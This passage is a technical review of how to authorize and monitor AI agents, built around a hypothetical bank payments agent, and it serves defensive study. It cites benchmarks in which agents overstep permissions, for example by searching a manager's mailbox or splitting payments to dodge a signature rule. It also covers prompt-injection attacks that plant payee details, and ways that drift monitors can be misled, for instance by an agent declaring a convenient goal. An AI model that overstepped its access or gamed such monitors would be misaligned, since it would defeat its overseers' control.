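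| Models | Tasks completed | Runs with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models | 90–93% | 43–61% |
| Three Mistral models and MiniMax-M2.7 | 71–83% | 24–39% |
| Three Llama models | 27–63% | 3–17% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped most often. They were the best at these tasks but not necessarily the most capable overall, since the top group includes a model with only 4 billion parameters, and Cao and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI or Google. Size was a poor predictor of drift, as the largest Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, drifted slightly less than the smallest.

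Most of the tasks analysed did not require the agent to overstep. On 86% of them, at least one run by one of eight models succeeded without any drift. Among the three models that drifted in more than half of their runs, a task that led to drift once did so in roughly 83% to 86% of repeated runs. In finance and e-commerce, the field closest to the payments agent's work, 40% of runs across all models involved drift.

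The benchmark is a stress test built from tasks that Cao and colleagues chose to tempt agents, so these figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Two models attempted each draft task four times, and the automatic filter kept the task only if at least two of the eight attempts triggered a planned violation. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate, at 61%, which may partly reflect this selection. When a person checked 20 of the finished tasks, the compliant route was feasible in only 14, so some of the measured drift may come from flawed tasks. On the other hand, the software misses any violation that the designers didn't think to list. The benchmark also leaves out delegation to sub-agents.

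A bank would find drift harder to detect than the researchers did, because it has no list of violations for each task. When the payments agent searches the manager's mailbox, it presents valid credentials and the mail service records a permitted read. An investigator would find no stolen password and no malicious text. The output may look better than usual, since the manager receives a fuller explanation of the disputed invoice. Reading too much data was the most common kind of drift for nearly every model. It tended to happen in the early and middle parts of a run, before the payments agent would have made a transfer that might prompt someone to look.

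Reconsidering permissions when the goal changes doesn't help here, because the goal is still to reconcile the invoice. CAM could stop the search if the policy for that goal excluded the manager's mailbox. But the boundaries in the benchmark come partly from unwritten professional norms, and the bank would have to write those norms down before software could enforce them.

Tighter control can also stop the agent from doing its job. Cao and colleagues ran four of the models in a framework that separates planning from execution. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, drift fell from 61% to 8% of runs, largely because the agent got less done. Its success rate among the runs without drift fell from 94% to 23%. The researchers suggest limiting early data gathering and checking later in a run whether the task is already complete, but they don't test either safeguard. A bank that tries them should measure completed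 work as well as violations, so that it doesn't mistake an agent that gets little done for a safe one.

### What cloud providers and NIST offer

The large cloud providers now sell some of these controls. In March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a service that uses a gateway outside the agent's code to check each of the agent's tool calls against the customer's rules (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the rules can depend on the user's identity and the tool's inputs, and the service logs each decision. The gateway blocks any call that no rule allows, but AWS makes clear that this applies only to traffic that passes through it. A script that calls the payments service directly would escape the check.

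AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule for a refund tool, written in the Cedar policy language, that lets only a user called John issue refunds, and only for $500 or less. The example also shows, apparently by accident, how easily a rule can depart from its purpose. The published code permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

For the payments agent, such a rule could limit the payee and the amount, which a role can't do. However, a rule based on the user and the tool's inputs doesn't distinguish an edit that someone requested from the same edit made during a reconciliation. In August 2026, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reported on a new AWS policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can take an agent's earlier calls into account.

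Dogwood partly addresses stale decisions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AWS ends open sessions when a company adds or changes one of these history-based rules. The agent's next request fails, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. This works like ACCA's version number, but the trigger is an edit to the rules. A change in the evidence behind a rule would not end sessions until someone edited the rule.

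The history-based rules are harder to enforce across chains of agents. AWS links an agent's actions across several services through a token sent with the request. AWS's own components pass the token on automatically within one account and region. If the bank routes requests through its own gateway, it has to write code to forward the token, and AWS can't enforce the rules where the token is missing.

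Google and Microsoft put more emphasis on identity. Google's Agent Identity and Agent Gateway became generally available in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*). According to Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview*, each agent receives its own certificate and a token tied to that certificate, so a thief who copies only the token should be unable to use it. Administrators write rules that allow or deny an agent's access to particular tools, endpoints and other agents. With separate identities, the bank's logs could at least distinguish the payments agent from the employee it works for.

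Microsoft's equivalent, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). Administrators approve a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, and every agent created from it inherits the same settings. Microsoft says that disabling the blueprint shuts down all of those agents at once. That would help in an attack, but it would also stop agents that were behaving normally. The product can also block agents that show unusual activity. Microsoft has described a plan for agents to request short-lived tokens that cover only what they need, such as one file. With such tokens, the payments agent would not have kept write access from its old clean-up job.

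These vendors' descriptions of their own products are weak evidence that the products prevent overreach. A certificate proves which agent is searching the manager's mailbox, but the bank still has to decide whether reconciling an invoice justifies the search.

NIST has so far published questions and a list of candidate standards. Booth and colleagues ask whether authorization policies can update when an agent's context changes, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf. Their candidates include:

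- OAuth, which governs the tokens that give software access to a service
- SPIFFE, a framework for giving software verifiable identities, whose format Google uses for its agents
- Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard that supports delegation and policies that update in response to events

The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk by one of the draft's authors. In a separate NIST consultation, companies including the identity provider Okta called for unique credentials for agents, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

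NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), has a summary of the comments, and NIST is accepting more on a rolling basis. NIST is still deciding on the project's scope, and the page lists no practice guide. For now, a bank that wants continuous authorization has to assemble it from vendors' products and its own rules, with no official design to compare it with.

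The initial project would cover only agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This exclusion matters if the furniture supplier also has an agent, which might ask the bank's agent to correct an account number. The bank would need to know whom the supplier's agent represents and whether it has the authority to make the request. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that controls for such exchanges depend on missing infrastructure, including agent identity standards.

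## Rules over sequences of actions

An agent can have authority for every request it makes and still break one of the bank's rules. Suppose the bank requires a director's signature on any payment above £20,000, and the payments agent settles a £54,000 invoice in three transfers of £18,000. Each transfer is within the agent's limit, but splitting the payment avoids the required signature. Wang and colleagues describe an investment agent that breaks a rule by omitting a step. It researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and executes a trade. Each step is acceptable on its own, but the firm's policy requires an independent approval between the analysis and the trade.

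To find such faults, software needs a record of what the agent has already done. The general technique, called runtime verification, checks the events of a running program against a formally stated rule.

### A dual-control rule as a state machine

Dual control is the practice of requiring a second party to approve a sensitive operation. MI9 turns each sequence rule into a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them only when particular events occur. Wang and colleagues describe a machine for bank transfers that works like this:

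| Current state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent calls the bank-transfer tool | Pending approval, and a 60-second timer starts |
| Pending approval | An approval from a manager arrives in time | Accepted |
| Pending approval | 60 seconds pass without one | Violation |

If the payments agent calls the tool for the £18,400 furniture invoice and a manager approves 35 seconds later, the state machine accepts the sequence. Other events, such as opening an email, leave its state unchanged. Violations go to the escalation controller.

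The engine doesn't have to reread the trace when an event arrives, because the current state holds everything the rule needs from the past. Processing an event takes O(k) time, where k is the number of patterns active for that agent. With twelve active patterns, the engine makes about twelve short checks per event, whether the task has produced ten events or ten thousand. Wang and colleagues usually keep patterns to fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them, and the dual-control rule needs only two.

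However, the engine deletes a machine when its pattern is complete or the agent's session ends. If the payments agent pays an invoice on Monday and pays it again in a new session on Thursday, no machine remains to connect the two payments.

The order of events in the example is also odd, because the machine waits for approval after the transfer event, whereas MI9's authorization module requires approval before use. In the furniture trace, the manager approved at step 11 and the agent made the transfer at step 12. The machine would ignore the approval because it would still be idle at step 11. It would then start its timer at step 12 and report a violation a minute later, although everyone had followed the procedure. The rule makes sense if the transfer event is a request that the payments service holds until the manager responds, but not if the money has already been sent, because her approval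 could no longer affect the transfer.

The bank also has to match each approval to the right payment. MI9 keeps separate machines for each agent, so the manager's approval has to carry the payments agent's identifier to reach the correct machine. If the agent starts two transfers within a minute, one approval might satisfy the rule for both. Including the payee, the amount and a transfer number in the rule would prevent this, but the bank would then need a separate machine for each pending transfer.

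### Late events and false alarms

Telemetry can arrive late or out of order. MI9 buffers events for a short window to reorder them, and processes later arrivals as they come. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that late events may cause missed violations "but never false positives", and conclude that the system will never halt a legitimate workflow by mistake.

The dual-control rule is a counterexample. Suppose the manager approves 50 seconds after the transfer request, but a network fault delays the record of her approval by 20 seconds. The timer expires at 60 seconds, and the engine reports a missing approval. The record arrives at 70 seconds and shows that she approved in time. The engine could wait a few seconds past the deadline for records that arrive out of order, but a record that arrived after that wait would cause the same error.

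Wang and colleagues' claim is more plausible for rules that prohibit a sequence, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email. If the record of the file access is missing, the pattern is incomplete and the engine misses the violation. But when a rule requires an event, a missing record looks like a violation. This applies to deadlines, and to rules that require approval before payment if the approval record arrives after the payment record.

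A longer wait reduces these false alarms but delays the response to real violations. Before it restricts the agent, the bank could instead query the system where managers enter their approvals. Wang and colleagues argue that stopping legitimate work often does more harm than occasionally missing a violation. That may be true of routine reconciliation, but an unrecoverable transfer could easily do more harm than a short delay.

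### Holding the payment until the check is complete

A sequence rule can detect an unapproved transfer without preventing it. To stop the payment, the bank has to hold it until the engine has evaluated the rule. The payments service would wait for the manager's approval and then release the money or cancel the request. If the approval record were lost, the money would not move and the request would have to be repeated.

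Recorded attacks suggest how many more attacks software could stop if it held each call while checking the rules. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. They applied five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion. The recordings included 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of them, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. Software that holds calls could also stop the middle group, whereas software that reads the records afterwards would be too late. Either approach might prevent fewer attacks in live use than in these replays, because an agent might respond to a blocked call by trying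 another route.

Evaluating a rule's conditions adds little delay. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a system that intercepts an agent's action before it runs. For a code-writing agent, the evaluation took 2.83 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 25 seconds. A person takes much longer to respond, and 60 seconds is a tight deadline for a manager who may be in a meeting. If the payments service holds the money, the bank can give her several hours.

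GAAT's timings are harder to interpret. Pathak and Jain report a median of 127 milliseconds from the end of a span to enforcement. If the span covers the transfer itself, enforcement after it ends can stop the agent's next step but not the transfer. Yet they count a violation as prevented only if GAAT blocked it before the operation was complete, and they don't explain how this is consistent with timing enforcement from the end of a span. In about 15 of the roughly 37 violations that GAAT missed, enforcement came within 2 milliseconds of the operation's completion.

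### Approvals and payees in the record

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but fired on 79.2% of harmless runs. None of the 6,899 recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains an approval event, because the user gives one instruction at the start and can't respond after that. A rule requiring approval before payment therefore flags every payment. These false alarms result more from the recordings than from the rules, but a bank could easily get the same result if its managers approve payments in a system that sends nothing to the agent telemetry.

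Even the same calls in the same order can be harmless in one run and harmful in another. Kekatos and colleagues compare two runs in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the money goes to a supplier that appears in the transaction history. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule can distinguish them if it refers to the payee, p, as well as to the type of action. It reports a violation when

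transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known(p)

where ◆ means "at some earlier point in the trace". In words, the agent is paying someone who had not previously appeared as a party to the account's transactions. Compared with a rule that flagged any unapproved payment, this one reduced alerts on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs in this comparison, but 700 harmless runs from many models also showed a clear reduction.

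The rule depends on where the payee's details come from. Kekatos and colleagues found that an attacker could usually defeat a simple version by planting text that made an unknown payee look familiar. When the rule accepted only details from a lookup the agent had made itself, the planted-text attacks they tested failed, and the rule caught as many of the original attacks as before. The payments agent should therefore check account numbers against the bank's own supplier records, and a person should confirm any payee not listed there.

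### Rules that span several agents

In the online shop that Pathak and Jain describe, a European customer's data goes from an order agent to a shipping agent and then to an analytics agent in the US, and each handover passes its own check. It would be hard to catch this sequence with a separate state machine for each agent, because the two handovers belong to different agents' histories.

GAAT instead attaches the lineage to the data. At the second handover, the event records that the data is personal data from the EU, that it has passed from the order agent through the shipping agent, and that its destination is in the US. The residency policy can then deny the operation based on that event alone.

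The payments agent could break a rule about changed bank details in much the same way. A sub-agent could update the furniture supplier's account number and the payments agent could pay the new account a minute later, so that no single agent has done both. If each account number is stored with the time of its last change and the agent that made it, a rule that checks only the payment can require a manager to confirm any recently changed account.

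Lineage can also lead to unnecessary blocks. If the shipping agent sends only a count of parcels for each country, the lineage still leads back to customers' addresses even though the count may identify nobody, so someone has to decide when data stops being personal. Pathak and Jain compared GAAT with several other enforcement systems but didn't give those systems GAAT's lineage records, so the comparison doesn't show whether they could have enforced the residency rule with the same information.

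### Combining policies

A single transfer may be subject to a spending limit, a dual-control rule and a data residency policy, and these can give different results. In GAAT, each policy returns an action, a, and a confidence score, c, between 0 and 1. Pathak and Jain rank the actions from strictest to most lenient as deny, quarantine, flag and allow. When two policies apply to the same event, GAAT takes the stricter action and the higher score:

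(a₁, c₁) ∥ (a₂, c₂) = (max(a₁, a₂), max(c₁, c₂))

If the residency policy denies a transfer that the other policies allow, the transfer is denied. The order of evaluation doesn't matter, because the strictest decision always applies. Adding a policy can't make the result more lenient, so a team can add a rule without cancelling someone else's.

This guarantee depends on the ranking. Quarantine, which isolates the agent, is the most severe of GAAT's enforcement levels, but it is below deny in the ranking above. If one policy calls for quarantine and a new policy calls for denial, the combined action is denial. If quarantine here also means isolating the agent, the new policy weakens the response.

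The confidence score can also mislead, because it may come from a different policy than the action. If one policy allows a transfer with a confidence of 0.95 and another denies it with a confidence of 0.50, the result is a denial with a confidence of 0.95. Anyone reading the record would overestimate the confidence behind the denial.

Under strict combination, the policies' mistakes also add up. GAAT's prototype runs 25 policies. If each wrongly blocked one legitimate payment in a thousand, independently of the others, together they would block about 2.5% of legitimate payments (1 − 0.999²⁵). Adding a policy never weakens enforcement, but it can make the payments agent less useful.

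The policy language Cedar combines rules differently. It denies a request unless a "permit" policy matches it, and any matching "forbid" policy overrides every permit. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove these properties and to prove that the order of evaluation doesn't affect the result. Because a new permit policy can widen access and a new forbid policy can only restrict it, the bank should review new permits more carefully. It should use forbid policies for limits that no later permit should override.

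### Policy languages and enforcers

Open Policy Agent, the open-source engine that evaluates GAAT's policies, separates decisions from enforcement. An application sends structured data to the engine, which evaluates it against rules written in a language called Rego and returns a decision. The decision can be more detailed than allow or deny. For example, it could instruct the payments service to hold a transfer and request a manager's approval. Cedar also leaves enforcement to the application, which requests a decision and then performs or refuses the operation. Neither engine can block a transfer if the payments service doesn't request a decision or doesn't follow it.

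Neither engine tracks an agent's history by default, so for sequence rules the bank has to supply the relevant history with the request or keep it in data the engine can use. Both also have a default that could let a payment through when information is missing. When a Cedar policy produces an error, Cedar skips it so that one faulty policy doesn't shut down a whole application. For example, a forbid policy might block payments to suppliers tagged "under review" in their records. If a supplier's record has no tags field, the policy produces an error, and the payment goes ahead if any permit policy matches. Cedar reports these errors with its decision, so the bank's code could refuse a payment whenever there is one.

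In Open Policy Agent, a reference to a missing field gives an undefined result. One example in its documentation allows a configuration when the list of violations is empty. A payment policy written the same way could allow a payment it should block after a software update renames a telemetry field, because the rule that checks the field would add nothing to the list. Requiring the necessary fields to be present would prevent this.

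Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response that enforces the rule. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider its plan. For the payments agent, the condition could be that the payee isn't on the approved list. Conditions are ordinary program functions, so a developer can make them depend on the agent's history, but Kekatos and colleagues argue that such custom code is hard to audit and reuse.

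Two newer systems have policy languages that can express rules about an agent's earlier actions. A policy in *Sapien* (2026) describes the sequences of tool calls that an agent may make, and the system permits a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, could begin an allowed sequence. A policy for invoices might require the agent to read the invoice, find the order, obtain approval for an amount and pay that same amount. This would stop the agent from skipping the approval, but also from making a sensible extra lookup that the policy didn't provide for. *Sapien* offers placeholders that expand into further rules during the task, which should make it less rigid.

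*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies its rules while the model is generating a tool call, so the call complies before any software tries to run it. This requires some control over how the model generates output, which a bank that rents a model from a provider may not have.

The choice of monitor may matter less than the rule and the data. Kekatos and colleagues combined their five rules into one formula and ran it on another set of 483 recorded attacks, using their own monitor and three existing ones. All four monitors flagged the same 347 attacks.

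### Writing and maintaining the rules

Whichever of these languages the bank uses, its payments staff and engineers have to write the rules together. Payments staff know which transfers need a second signature, and engineers know which event represents a transfer and which tools can move money. Someone also has to update the rules whenever the agent gets a new tool.

Matching rules to tools is error-prone. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types by keywords in their names. One keyword, "ack", was meant to identify acknowledgements but also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The corrected sorting fully agreed with labels assigned by hand on 47 of 54 tool names. If a bank's engineers add a payment tool called "settle_now", a rule that looks only for "transfer" won't apply to it.

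Even rules written for specific risks can flag a lot of harmless behaviour. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote 25 rules for code-writing agents, one for each type of risk in a benchmark. The rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless on inspection. For four of the risk types, every flagged program was harmless.

Language models can draft rules, but people still need to review them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write rules from descriptions and examples. The rules caught 87% of risky code in new cases. Some failed because o1 followed the examples too closely, such as by protecting only the sensitive files they named. For household robots, o1 turned a vague instruction about avoiding unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant. A newer model might do better, but given an instruction such as "be careful with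 unusual payments", it would still have to guess what the bank considers unusual.

Before turning on a new rule, the bank can replay it against stored traces, much as Kekatos and colleagues did with recorded attacks. If the rule would have stopped half of last month's legitimate payments, the payments staff can correct it before it delays payments to suppliers. But the bank can test a rule only against data its traces contain, so testing a rule about account numbers requires traces that recorded them, at least in hashed form.

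## Detecting drift from an agent's usual behaviour

Once the bank discovers that the payments agent has stopped opening delivery records, it can write a rule requiring this step, but the agent may skip a different one next time. Drift detection compares the agent's recent traces with its earlier ones to look for any such change.

*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that rules forbidding particular actions can't detect all drift from an agent's usual behaviour. If two ways of working use only permitted actions, any mixture of them does too. An agent can therefore move gradually from one to the other without triggering a rule, however different they are.

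### A separate baseline for each goal

The payments agent mostly reads when it reconciles invoices, but writes much more when it corrects supplier records. If the bank used one baseline for both tasks, a busy week of corrections would look like drift. MI9 therefore keeps a separate baseline for each goal, covering how often each type of event occurs, which tools the agent uses and how it orders its steps. Wang and colleagues give the example of a compliance agent that starts raising fewer alerts while its goal is still to monitor trading thresholds. Because the goal hasn't changed, MI9 treats the drop as drift and alerts a person.

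To compare event frequencies, MI9 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of proportions are. If pᵢ is the baseline share of event type i, qᵢ its recent share and mᵢ the average of the two, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for two sets with no event type in common. An event type with a share of zero in one set adds nothing to that set's half of the formula.

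Suppose 70% of the payments agent's calls during reconciliation normally read documents, 25% query the purchase-order database and 5% write to a record. Last week, the shares were 50%, 25% and 25%.

| Call | Baseline p | Recent q | Average m | p log₂(p/m) | q log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.156 | −0.132 |
| Query | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Write | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.079 | 0.184 |

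The last two columns add up to 0.129, and half of that gives a divergence of about 0.065. The bank would want to know about this change, because the share of calls that alter records has risen fivefold.

Now suppose the agent works exactly as before, but a software update renames the query tool. The old name's share falls from 0.25 to 0 and the new name's share rises from 0 to 0.25, so the average for each is 0.125. Each half of the formula then contains one term of 0.25 × log₂ 2, and the divergence is 0.25, almost four times the score of the worrying change, even though this change is harmless.

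Any threshold that alerts the bank to the extra writes would also alert it to the new name. The bank can fix this case by giving each tool an identifier that stays the same when the tool is renamed. It could also track writes and payments separately, since the divergence depends only on the shares of calls, not on what each call can do.

Shares also leave out the order of events. An agent that pays before looking up the purchase order makes the same calls in the same proportions as one that looks it up first. Counting pairs of consecutive events would show the difference, but with 50 event types there are 2,500 possible pairs, and most would be too rare to compare reliably.

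For continuous measures such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values, so one very slow task has little effect. Suppose four past reconciliations took 40, 44, 47 and 52 seconds, and four recent ones took 29, 31, 33 and 45. If each recent time is compared with each past one, the recent time is longer in only two of the 16 pairs, compared with about eight if nothing had changed. The agent may be faster because it skips the delivery records. But a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the bank needs more data. With thousands of invoices, the test could detect a difference of half a second that has no practical importance, so the bank should also set a minimum size for a change that counts.

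### Thresholds, slow drift and new agents

MI9 applies these statistics to a sliding window of recent events and sets its alert thresholds based on how much the agent's behaviour has varied in the past. A poorly chosen threshold can cause a change to go unnoticed. In simulations for *Recursive Governance* (2026), which uses a different drift measure, one agent with artificially added drift triggered only a mild warning at a badly calibrated threshold of 0.126, but a serious one when the threshold was recalibrated to about 0.052.

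Slow drift is hard to detect if the baseline moves too. Suppose the share of invoices for which the payments agent opens the delivery record falls by ten percentage points a week, from 95% to 35% over six weeks. If the bank refreshes the baseline every week, no weekly comparison gives a divergence above about 0.02, although comparing the last week with the first gives 0.32. Wang and colleagues don't say how often MI9 refreshes an established baseline. A bank could keep a fixed baseline from a period it has reviewed, along with a recent one.

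A new agent has no history to compare its behaviour with. Where possible, MI9 uses a baseline from a similar goal. Otherwise it starts with "conservative thresholds", refines them as data accumulates, and uses general anomaly detection in the meantime. It isn't clear whether "conservative" means alerting on small deviations, which would produce many false alarms, or only on large ones, which would leave a new agent with little monitoring.

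The baseline may also contain faults from the start. If the payments agent has searched the manager's mailbox since its first day, those searches will count as normal behaviour. Cao and colleagues call this kind of overreach authorization drift. Someone should read a sample of the early traces before the bank adopts them as the baseline.

### Goals that the agent declares

MI9 chooses a baseline according to the agent's recorded goal, which may come from the model's own text. If the payments agent edits supplier records during a reconciliation, the share of writes rises well above the baseline. But if it first declares a goal of maintaining supplier data, the detector compares the edits with a baseline in which edits are common. Inconsistent wording can also cause errors when the agent isn't trying to evade detection. If it describes its task as "processing" an invoice one day and "reconciling"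 it the next, the system might treat these as two goals and have too little history for either.

MI9 compares an agent's declared goals with its behaviour, which offers some protection here too. It also takes outside context into account, and it adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour consistently fits the new goal. Meanwhile, it keeps checking for signs that the agent is manipulating its goals. Wang and colleagues don't specify how closely the behaviour has to fit, or what counts as outside context.

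Checking an agent's declared goal against its behaviour is fairly weak, because an agent that declares a goal of correcting records and then corrects them will pass whether or not anyone asked for the corrections. An open request in the bank's own system is better evidence, and the bank could take the goal from that request instead of from the agent.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's account of itself can be a poor guide to its decisions. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested three open-weight models in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a scenario with a compliance decision and pushed back on its answer. All three models promised to comply, but their decisions under pressure differed significantly. The experiment tested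 promises rather than declared goals, so it is only indirectly relevant to MI9.

Even when the goal is genuine, the statistics can't show whether a change is acceptable. The payments agent might open fewer delivery records because the purchase-order system now displays delivery confirmations, which would be sensible, but the same figures could mean that it pays for goods that never arrived. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from goal drift. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a baseline isn't enough without a criterion for when drift matters. In Wang and colleagues' example of a trading agent whose position sizes change, MI9 limits the sizes until a person reviews the case.

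### Ordinary causes of change

A new model is often the cause of drift. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs by coding agents. On 110 shared tasks, with the same surrounding software, agents took an average of 24.4 actions with GPT-5.4 and 12.8 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average for Claude Opus models fell from 47.2 with version 4.6 to 33.2 with version 4.8, then rose to 47.6 with Opus 5. Changing a setting can have a similar effect. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level tested increased the average from 24.2 to 43.4 actions. If the payments agent behaves like these coding agents, a routine upgrade could change its event counts more than a serious fault would.

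Badertdinov and Golubev also measured how much an unchanged agent varies. They repeatedly split one agent's runs in half and compared the halves on six measures, such as the number of actions and the share spent exploring. At least one measure differed in 30.5% of these comparisons, but three or more differed in only 0.8%. When they compared agents that used different models but solved tasks at nearly the same rate, three or more measures differed in 96.7% of pairs. Requiring several measures to change together would therefore avoid many false alarms, but it could miss a fault that affects only one measure.

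A bank may not know that its model has changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. They compared the probabilities the models gave to possible next words and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record to confirm these changes, but concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after such a change, a customer's compliance documents may describe a different model from the one in use.

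When the bank does know that the model has changed, its old baseline is of little use. *Recursive Governance* proposes suspending the agent and rebuilding the baseline. But a baseline built only from the new model's behaviour will include any faults in that behaviour. Kang and colleagues found that, with the same instructions and memory, some model changes caused significant drift in compliance decisions and others did not. They recommend testing what the agent does after each change. The bank could run the old and new versions on the same stored invoices, with payments disabled, and have its payments staff examine the cases where the two differ.

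Changes to an agent's tools can temporarily alter its behaviour. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tool servers that developers had altered, for example by adding, merging or redescribing tools. The changes disrupted previously stable workflows, and the agents made many redundant errors through trial and error. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use per task before their environment changed, 12.70 on the first affected task and 11.21 by the fourth. This supports MI9's focus on persistent drift, although waiting four tasks would be too slow for a bank if the extra calls were payments.

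Sometimes an agent fails because it keeps doing what it did before. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents that keep using a tool the way they remember after the tool has silently changed. In one case, the agent calls a calendar service the old way, the service stores the event without its participants, and the agent tells the user that the event is scheduled. Across the tests, experienced agents failed most tasks after such a change, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. A drift detector would have little to detect, because the agent's calls are the same as before.

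Accumulated memory can change an agent's work without changing which tools it calls. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits along with unrelated professional tasks. In one scenario, the user's habit of skimming novels led the agent to choose "quick" validation over "comprehensive" before a large update to a product catalogue. The models moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers selected the scenarios that produced the strongest effect, so these are worst-case figures. They scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having settings open to this kind of influence. They then ran the same stress test on 50 of the flagged tools and induced the effect in 42.

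If the payments agent remembered that its manager dislikes waiting, it might set a supplier check to "quick". The check would still appear in the trace and the event frequencies would be unchanged, so a detector would have to compare the values passed to tools to catch this. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index that compares these values, along with measures of how often and in what order an agent calls its tools. *DriftGuard* (2026) also treats the choice of tool, its arguments and the structure of the execution separately. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) notes that the evidence for *Agent Drift*'s index comes from 847 simulated workflows. The bank would also need telemetry that records tool arguments, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

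### Why most alerts can be false

Security teams worry most about behaviour changes caused by attacks, and researchers have tested detectors for attacks more thoroughly than detectors for gradual drift. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied agents hijacked by instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Most of their detectors learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless sessions, whereas MI9 compares an agent with its own past behaviour. Their results therefore don't measure MI9's detector or show how well any detector finds gradual changes, but the relationship they demonstrate between rare events and false alerts also applies to drift detection.

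The researchers audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. In a working bank, successful hijacks are likely to be a small, unknown fraction of sessions.

Suppose a share π of sessions are attacks. A detector catches a fraction TPR of them, its true positive rate, and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless sessions, its false positive rate. Correct alerts are then π × TPR of all sessions and false alerts are (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all alerts:

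precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

One detector in the study combined counts of each tool's use with behavioural features such as trace length, and had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

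With an alert threshold set using only training data, the detector caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, 1,000 sessions contain 20 attacks and 980 harmless sessions. The detector would catch about 15 of the attacks and raise about 188 false alerts. Its precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, its precision would be 0.80.

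| Information used by the detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, without tool names | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |

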